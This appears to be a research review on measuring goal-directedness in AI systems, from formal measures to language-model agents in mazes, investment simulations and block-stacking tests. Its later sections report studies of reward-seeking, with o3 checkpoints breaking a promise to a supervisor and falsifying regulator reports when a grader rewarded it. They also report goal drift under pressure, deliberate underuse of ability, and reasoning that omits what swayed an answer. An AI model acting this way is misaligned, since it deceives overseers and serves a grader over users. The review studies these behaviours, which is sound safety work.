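The true reward could score higher in the first row because the search can miss the best utility function. The score for the true reward mostly fell as the goal became easier, because more policies do well at an easy task, so doing well is weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing the goal. The score from the search stayed high because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares. Its behavior looked directed at only those squares, although its reward function treated all goal squares alike.

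The agents in this experiment pursued their actual rewards perfectly, so weaker pursuit of the goal can't explain the drop in the first column. MacDermott and colleagues say that MEG should be read as the evidence a set of measurements provides, and that a lack of evidence for a goal doesn't show that the goal is absent. They also warn that the score depends heavily on the choice of measurements. Any system that never acts at random gets the maximum score if the observer may choose a utility function over the system's own actions, which is the empty utility function again. The robot with a table of rules scores 0 for fetching parcels from anywhere in the warehouse and 1.39 for being in corridor C.

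### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) instead defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may block the water as well as anything could, but it isn't an agent under this definition because it wouldn't change shape if someone widened the pipe. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit is an agent because it would change them if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price.

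Their main example is another mouse, which stands on the middle of three icy squares. It can go left or right, but a quarter of the time it slips and ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse goes right, which gets it the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If the experimenters usually put the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it goes left. It also goes left if they make the ice so slippery that it usually ends up on the side opposite the one it chose.

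The mouse responds to both changes, so the experimenters still don't know whether it wants the cheese or just wants to be on a particular square. To find out, they can stop its position from affecting whether it gets the cheese. A mouse that wants cheese then stops responding to how slippery the ice is. Kenton and colleagues turned this reasoning into an algorithm that identifies which parts of a system make decisions and what each is trying to affect. They proved the algorithm correct under certain assumptions, including that agents always maximise expected utility and that experimenters can change every causal link.

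An engineer could run a test like this in the warehouse by rewiring the robot's steering so that the command for corridor C takes it into corridor A. If the planner's world model is still learning, it will update to reflect the change, and the planner will send different commands. The robot with the table of rules will keep sending the old commands, and so will a planner whose world model has stopped learning.

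Kenton and colleagues accept results of this kind. If a heater starts cooling the room, the thermostat connected to it won't adapt, so the thermostat is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, which stop adapting once training ends. They think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. This is a problem for the view that having the parts of a planner is enough, though not for Byrnes, because the AGI he describes never stops learning.

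This test inspired the work of MacDermott and colleagues, but they criticise it for giving only a yes or no and for being hard to apply in practice. It also requires someone to decide which variables describe the rules by which the world works and which describe ordinary events. The same situation can be drawn either way, and the algorithm finds an agent in only one of the drawings. But MacDermott and colleagues concede that the test has an advantage over MEG. MEG covers only the situations the system actually gets into, so two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if a single early choice sends them to different places.

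### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, had earlier proposed comparing two kinds of explanation for a system's behaviour. A device is a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an agent is something that pursues a goal more or less well. An observer who starts out thinking that each is equally likely can use Bayes' rule to update on what she sees:

P(agent) = G / (G + D)

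G is the average probability of the observed behaviour under the agent explanations, and D is the same average under the device explanations. Both averages give more weight to more plausible explanations.

In a simplified version for the warehouse, the only possible goal is to fetch the parcel, and a device is a table that lists one corridor for each of the four places where the parcel could be. There are 4⁴, or 256, such tables, and the observer considers them equally plausible. When the parcel is in corridor C, an agent with this goal is certain to go there, and so is a device using any of a quarter of the tables. Seeing the robot fetch a parcel from corridor C therefore raises the probability that it is an agent from 50% to 1 / (1 + 1/4), or 80%. Further trips to fetch parcels from corridor C leave the probability at 80%. After the robot has fetched parcels from all four corridors, only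 one table still fits, and the probability is 256/257, or 99.6%. A robot that used that table would also be rated 99.6% likely to be an agent.

Orseau and colleagues tested their method on a triangle that moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the method classified it as a device with near certainty. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were almost 1,000 to 1 that it was an agent. It was still classified as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because the route was hard to find by accident. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was classified as a device. Shah would presumably disagree, since he considered a robot that follows walls to get out of a maze somewhat goal-directed.

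The method favours short descriptions, so a system without a planner can still count as goal-directed. AlphaGo's policy network reacts to each position without searching, but "it wants to win at Go" is far shorter than the long list of numbers needed to describe fully how it works. A thermostat is a borderline case because its mechanism and its goal can both be described briefly. Orseau and colleagues call the probability subjective because it depends on which explanations the observer considers and how plausible she finds them.

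In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) tried to measure goal-directedness without naming a goal. They consider two ways to produce a policy. One is to draw a reward function at random and train an agent to do well by it, and the other is to draw the policy itself at random. A policy's goal-directedness is its probability under the first method divided by its probability under the second.

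Suppose a robot can be in either of two rooms. At each moment it gets a reward that depends on the room, and it can stay or switch. The best policy is to go to the better room and remain there, so random rewards lead to one of two policies, each with probability 1/2. Random choice picks each of the four possible policies with probability 1/4, so these two score 2. A robot that keeps switching scores 0. However, the measure doesn't help at the warehouse junction. If each corridor has its own random reward, each is best a quarter of the time, and random choice also picks each one a quarter of the time, so every corridor scores 1.

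Real systems have too many possible policies to count, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to predict which method produced a given policy. In 10,000 small random environments, the most useful clue was whether the policy ever stayed where it was. Higher-scoring policies stayed put less often and tended to keep more options open. Xu and Rivera also fine-tuned a language model, LLaMA-2-7B, on maths problems, letting some versions learn from every word fragment of the text and others from only one. A classifier given the models' internal activity could tell these versions apart, even when they had trained on a different set of problems. Xu and Rivera assume that learning from rare signals is the counterpart of having a distant goal, but the classifier demonstrably detected only a difference in training.

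### The case against an objective measure

These four measures often give different results for the same robot. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard argue that more research won't produce a measure that settles how goal-directed a system is, because any such measure shows only how well the system fits the model someone uses to describe it.

Some of their objections concern special cases. A mouse might search hard for cheese in a maze that contains none. Since nothing it does can succeed, MEG gives it 0, the same as a mouse with no interest in cheese. MEG also gives 0 if every path leads to the goal. A measure that first assesses what a system can do, such as one researchers have applied to language models, might handle some of these cases. Rajcic and Søgaard think this sort of problem is fairly easy to fix.

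They consider it much harder to say exactly what a goal is. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece or any piece, and it may want to eat the cheese now or keep it from other mice. Each of these is a different goal, and there are always more details to add. If two mice compete for the cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and one of them may be bluffing, but MEG treats everything except the agent as a fixed background. Methods from game theory can deal with several agents, but the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Two warehouse robots racing for the same parcel would raise this problem too.

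Looking inside the system doesn't solve the problem either, in their view, because different mechanisms can pursue the same goal and part of a goal may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse could be searching for cheese while aware only that it is searching for something yellow. They also trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier given the networks' raw weights failed to identify which task each had learned. This is fairly weak evidence. They admit that their classifiers may have been unsuitable, and Bush and colleagues were able to read an agent's plans from its internal activity, which is usually much easier to interpret than its weights.

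Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) make a more general argument in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They start from a common account on which an agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each of these four conditions depends on a further choice somebody has to make, and they call a set of such choices a reference frame.

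The boundary between an agent and its environment is the clearest example of a property that depends on the frame. The physicist Niels Bohr pointed out that someone feeling their way with a stick can treat the stick either as part of themselves or as an object. Likewise, if a program uses a neural network to process what it sees, the agent can include the whole network or only its last few layers, and this choice can change quantities such as the agent's best possible policy. Adaptation also depends on the frame. A robot that always responds to the same situation in the same way adapts if turning at different junctions counts as a change in behaviour, but not if only a change in its rules counts. Goals depend on the frame too, because any behaviour fits some goal, so somebody has to choose which goals count as meaningful.

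Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. The speed of a car also depends on a reference frame, but drivers and police readily agree to measure it relative to the road. We lack a similar agreement for agency. Abel and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose a frame, and suggest that one could pick whichever gives the best predictions. They also say their argument is purely philosophical so far, with no precise definition of a frame and no formal proof.

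### What the code settles

A coded objective answers some of these objections, because nobody has to infer it from the planner's behaviour. An engineer who wonders whether the robot's goal is to get this parcel or any parcel can also check how the value function scores a state with a different parcel, which nobody can do with a mouse. She can also run the devaluation test with that parcel. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) proposes tests by intervention for a similar purpose, to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those with a mechanism that stores them.

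But the code doesn't determine which parts count as the robot. Suppose we count only the search and the value function, and treat the world model as a source of information. The robot with the swapped corridors then makes the best possible use of bad information and scores 1.39. If we also count the world model, the robot's own model of the warehouse is wrong and it scores 0.29. The boundary also affects the test with the rewired steering. An engineer who corrects a world model that has stopped learning has given the same robot new information, to which it adapts, unless the world model is part of the robot, in which case she has replaced the robot with a new one.

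The code also doesn't determine the level of description. Kenton and colleagues discuss a common design called actor-critic, in which an actor chooses whichever action a critic rates highest, and the critic learns to predict the reward that each action will bring. Their algorithm finds two agents in this design. The actor's objective is to get a high rating from the critic, and the critic's is to make accurate predictions. Neither agent on its own has reward as its objective. It is also correct to leave out the critic's ratings and describe only the action, its effects and the reward, in which case the same system is a single agent that tries to influence the world to get reward.

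Mistakes at this step can matter for safety. Kenton and colleagues show that someone who treats the actor as a mere mechanism, and the critic as the only agent, will wrongly conclude that the system is not trying to influence its reward. Byrnes's design also has one part that learns to predict what is good and another that acts on those predictions, so someone who examined each part separately could make a similar error.

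The right boundary and level depend on what someone wants to find out. Warehouse staff who want to predict where the robot will go have to include its map, along with any errors in it. An engineer looking for the cause of a wrong turn does better to examine each component separately. Anyone who wants to know whether the robot would resist retraining has to include how it learns and consider what all the parts do together.

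## Language-model agents given a goal in words

The AI agents that people use most today lack some of the parts that the by-design argument relies on. Each consists of a language model, a goal written in ordinary language, and a program that lets the model use tools such as a web browser or a file editor. Byrnes regards language models as a different class of algorithm, so he never claimed that his argument covers these agents. They may still seem goal-directed by design, because they write plans and act on them, and anyone can read the goal.

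### A robot that reads its goal

Suppose engineers replace the warehouse robot's planner with a language model. At the junction, a program sends the model the sentence "Fetch the parcel", a floor plan, a description of the camera image and a list of commands. The model writes that it will go down corridor C and pick up the parcel, then writes a command to enter the corridor. The program passes the command to the motors, adds a description of the next image to the text, and runs the model again.

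| Job | Planner | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the goal | A value function that scores predicted states | A sentence in the text that the model receives |
| Predicting results | A world model | The language model, if it makes predictions at all |
| Proposing plans | A search procedure | The language model |
| Choosing | Code that picks the highest score | The language model, by writing a command |

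The planner enters corridor C because that plan scores 0.59 and its code picks the highest score. The language-model agent has no such score. Its goal is text, as are the camera reports and everything the model has already written, and all of this text influences which words come next. The model may compare the four corridors before it writes "C", or it may write "C" because that is what it wrote on the last ten trips, and the program around it works the same way in both cases.

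Engineers could add the missing part with a script like the one that turns a predictor into a planner. The script would have the model rate the predicted result of each plan, and would then carry out the highest-rated plan. Premise 2 of the by-design argument, that the system picks its actions by predicting and scoring their results, would then be true of the whole agent. But the ratings would depend on how a language model reads a sentence, and they might change if somebody reworded the plans.

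### Beliefs and desires in a text file

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* makes something close to a by-design argument for these agents. Its main example is Smallville, a simulated town whose residents each run on a language model. Each has a written backstory and a file of memories. A program prompts the model to pick out the memories that matter, draw general conclusions from them, and plan the resident's day. The program adds the answers to the file and uses them to guide what the resident does next. One resident, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day asking for votes, and by evening the whole town was talking about his chances.

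On this view, the sentences in the file are the agent's beliefs, desires and plans because the program gives them those roles. The program has the model form plans that serve the desires, based on the beliefs, and those plans determine what the agent does. An observer can learn the agent's desires by reading the file.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think language agents avoid two common failures of reinforcement learning. Researchers once rewarded an AI for raising the bottom of a red Lego brick, hoping it would stack the brick on a blue one, but it learned to flip the brick over. They could have told a language agent to "put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos". In another experiment, an AI trained to open chests with keys kept collecting keys even when it had more than it needed. A language agent that knows what keys are for should collect only enough to open the chests. Goldstein and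 Kirk-Giannini started from a probability of about 10%, based on estimates by Joe Carlsmith, that the development of AGI would end in a catastrophic loss of control. The rise of language agents lowered this probability to 1.9% in one of their worked examples and 0.05% in another.

These reductions assume that the sentence in the file controls what the agent does. One reader pointed out that people plan using beliefs and desires stored in their brains as well as any they write down, whereas a language agent would have only the written ones. The reader also asked how much can be captured in text. The language model also has tendencies from training that the file doesn't list.

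Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini considered the worry that a future model might have its own goals and secretly work them into its plans. They replied that the model has no reason to mislead, because it isn't told that its answers drive an agent. They added that its weights stay fixed while the agent runs, so it would have to store any long-term scheme in the memory file, where people could read it. The second reply is still somewhat persuasive, but the first fits the agents of 2023 better than later ones, whose instructions often tell the model its role and which tools it can use.

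They were also not much troubled by evidence that a model's written reasoning can omit what influenced its answer. In the study they discuss, a hint in the prompt swayed the models' answers, and their written reasoning justified the suggested answer without mentioning the hint. The philosophers replied that language agents would not receive biased prompts, and that they themselves could not reproduce the effect with GPT-4. But an agent that reads email will read plenty of text that sways it.

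Perrier and Bennett (2025) raise a more general objection in *Position*, arguing that people should stop treating language-model agents as normal agents with coherent goals. They argue that adding a memory file and tools does not fix the underlying model's problems, such as unpredictability and a tendency to make things up. Goldstein and Levinstein are more sympathetic to describing language models in psychological terms, but they leave open whether the models have stable dispositions to act. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini go further and argue that, on a wide range of theories, certain existing AI systems have mental states and even wellbeing. The dispute over the by-design argument is narrower. It concerns how much the written goal determines what the agent does, which experiments can test.

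### Using less ability than it has

An agent may fail at its goal because it isn't able to do better or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and they measure it as

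GD = (actual result − random result) / (achievable result − random result)

The achievable result is what the agent would get if it made full use of its abilities. Suppose the goal is to build the highest possible tower from two of five blocks, and two blocks picked at random give 15 cm on average. If a model measures well enough to reach 17 cm but reaches 16.5 cm, its score is its 1.5 cm gain over random choice divided by the achievable gain of 2 cm, or 0.75. A less capable model still scores 1 if it makes full use of its abilities. Maximum entropy goal-directedness does not adjust for ability in this way.

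The experiments took place in Blocksworld, a simulated environment where an agent writes commands to measure and stack blocks. Each measurement has a random error of about 10% of the block's height. For a 9 cm block, the typical error is 0.9 cm, but averaging nine measurements reduces it to 0.3 cm. Everitt and colleagues told the models that they could improve their estimates by measuring as often as they liked.

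| Task | What the agent has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the highest two-block tower | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive effort | Given the heights, name the arrangement that makes two towers as equal as possible | Listing, evaluating and choosing arrangements |
| Plan and execute | Choose such an arrangement and build it | The same three, and building towers on request |
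| Combined | Do all this without knowing the heights | All of the above |

To find the achievable result in the first task, they asked each model to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that makes errors of this size and always picks the two blocks that seem tallest. In the two-tower tasks, the environment replaced the agent's action with a random one or interrupted the agent with an excerpt from Wikipedia, each with a probability of 20%.

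Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in the spring of 2025, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on tasks with three, four or five blocks. Most did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and appeared to fall slightly short only in the two tasks that required measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take several measurements, but it didn't, and its towers were worse as a result. GPT-4o could build towers almost perfectly on request but did no better than other models when it also had to decide what to build.

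Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it did much worse than its measuring ability allowed. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model and not just the task.

The scores measure only how the models pursue the goal in the prompt. Developers may also have trained these models to keep their answers short or to finish promptly, and a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing that aim well. A low score could also mean that the model didn't understand how the steps fitted together, although, judging by the logs, the models nearly always did. Everitt and colleagues could not systematically test the reasoning models of the time, because these often invented the environment's replies instead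 of waiting for them.

The warehouse planner can't reduce its effort in this way, because its programmers fixed how many plans it compares. It runs the same search whether choosing a corridor is the whole job or the first step of a longer one. The language models had an explicit goal and could measure well enough to do better, but nothing in the agent's design made them use that skill.

### A language model in a maze

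An agent can also make a poor move because it is mistaken about its surroundings. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, a 2026 conference paper, tests this in a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B. The model saw a complete maze as text and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. It chose an optimal move 97% of the time in 7-by-7 mazes and 79% of the time in 15-by-15 mazes. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on a habit such as heading for the top right corner.

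The researchers then added keys to the mazes. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of mazes, and three quarters of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. When two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them, the model collected the key 67% of the time. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had expected language agents to avoid this error. The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with goals because collecting keys is common in the games described in its training data.

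They also trained a small network to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity before it began to reason. The reconstructions were about 70% accurate. They showed roughly where the agent and the goal were, but were much less reliable about walls. Many of the model's mistakes made sense on this inaccurate map. In 11-by-11 mazes, 74% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the reconstructed one, though the figure was only 37% in the mazes with the most walls. Some of these matches must be coincidences, since there are only four possible moves.

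Another decoder predicted the model's next ten moves from the same kind of activity. It predicted them all at once so that it couldn't base later predictions on earlier ones. The table gives the share of mazes in which it got every move right up to a given point.

| Moves predicted correctly | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first | 40% | 54% | 25% |
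| The first four | 13% | 9% | 0.4% |
| The first five | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |

Reasoning made the next move easier to decode but later moves harder. The accuracy of the reconstructed maze also fell, from about 75% to 60%. This may be because the model's activity narrows from the overall route to the next step. The model may also no longer need to keep the route in its activity, since it can refer back to its written reasoning.

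So the model contains some information about a plan, although nobody gave it a planner. But the researchers did not show that this information causes its moves. Bush and colleagues went further with their Sokoban network. They changed its internal plan, and it took the other route. Until someone runs a similar test on this agent, the decoded moves are weaker evidence that premise 2 is true of it.

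### Drifting from the goal

The maze contained a key but no messages pressing the agent to act against its goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of investments at a fictional firm and gave each a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The models then received news articles and emails with pressure to do the opposite, such as complaints about low profits, but no instruction to change their goal. The drift score measures how much the share of the budget invested in line with the goal falls under pressure, so an agent that goes from 80% without pressure to 60% with it scores 0.2.

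All four models drifted to some extent. With a plainly stated goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for low emissions. Adding a reminder that this was the agent's "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments) in the hardest setting. Arike and colleagues found signs that models increasingly continued the pattern of their earlier actions as the record grew longer. This resembles the theory that animals form habits by repeating an action, whatever its results.

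Newer models do better on the original test. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran a similar simulation with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of these models drifted during 30 rounds of pressure, while the older GPT-4o mini did.

Newer models' resistance to drift often failed when they took over from a weaker agent. Menon and colleagues let GPT-4o mini drift for 30 rounds and then had a newer model continue from its record, with the goal still written at the top. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted further. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the written goal. In a related test, several models identified the right goal and spent new money accordingly, but kept the unsuitable shares they had inherited. The effect depends on the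 setting, since most models recovered well in a simulated emergency room where they had to rank patients.

Another of their experiments works much like the devaluation test. After a model had pursued profit for 15 rounds, the experimenters rewrote its instructions to make low emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently carried on as before, although Sonnet switched when it could reason at length first. The robot arm's code guarantees that it responds to a new target picture, but an engineer has to test whether a new goal changes what a language-model agent does.

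### What the grader rewards

Training can also give a model an aim that appears nowhere in its instructions. When developers use reinforcement learning to improve a language model, an automated grader scores the results. As long as the grader rewards what users want, a model that aims to help users behaves the same as one that aims for high scores. The same ambiguity arose when the scanner beeped at every delivery. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to resolve it.

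Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned copies of each model on thousands of invented memos, articles and textbooks about what graders and users prefer. They did this because a capable model told in its prompt that the grader and the users disagree may recognise this as a test. One copy was trained on documents saying that graders prefer one style of code and users another, and a second copy on documents saying the reverse. If each copy then writes in the style it learned graders prefer, its beliefs about the grader are influencing its work.

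The method passed most of its trials on three models that the researchers had trained to please different groups. One was trained to please graders, another to please users and the third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks the method correctly identified which group each model was trained to please, but on three other tests the model trained to please users appeared to favor graders slightly.

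They then applied it to four stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. This increase was clear in some tests and uncertain in others. The models' behavior changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

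In a test of honesty, an agent had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool it needed to finish its task. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing by any means while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
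| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Further training made the model's honesty depend more on what the grader was supposed to reward. It did not make the model less honest in every case, since the late version broke fewer promises than the early one when it had learned that honesty was rewarded. A second test, in which the agent could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

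These versions are not the o3 that OpenAI released, and the documents may have made their subject unusually prominent in the models' reasoning. The experiment also doesn't show whether the models pursue the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. But the tendency sometimes appeared without any invented documents. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, describes a late version that was asked for a random odd number and answered 4 after seeing a stray note indicating that a grader rewarded even ones.

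### How much of the argument carries over

Premise 1, that a system which picks actions by predicting and scoring their results is goal-directed, is as plausible for language models as for any other system. Premise 2 fails as a claim about design, because nothing in the agent's construction requires the language model to predict and compare results. The model may still do so internally, and the decoded plans suggest that it does to some extent.

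Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's version of the argument has a similar gap. The program can ensure that the model receives the written goal at every step, but not that the model gives it more weight than a colleague's emails, the previous agent's record or what a grader once rewarded. The best recent models usually do give the goal more weight than a colleague's emails, so it can be a very good guide to their behaviour. But this result comes from particular tests of particular models, and may or may not hold for the next model.

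Premise 4, that there is no further use in asking what goal-directedness is, has the least support here. Under the definition Everitt and colleagues use, o3 may count as poorly goal-directed whenever its grader and the user disagree, even if it is pursuing the grader's approval very effectively. Someone deciding whether to trust it would need to know whether a given score refers to the user's goal or the grader's approval.

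An engineer can change the written goal in seconds and see whether the robot behaves differently, which is a practical advantage over a learned value function. If she changes "Fetch the parcel" to "Leave the parcel where it is" and the robot still drives down corridor C, she knows that something else is sending it there, and she will have to look for the cause in the record of its earlier trips or in its training.
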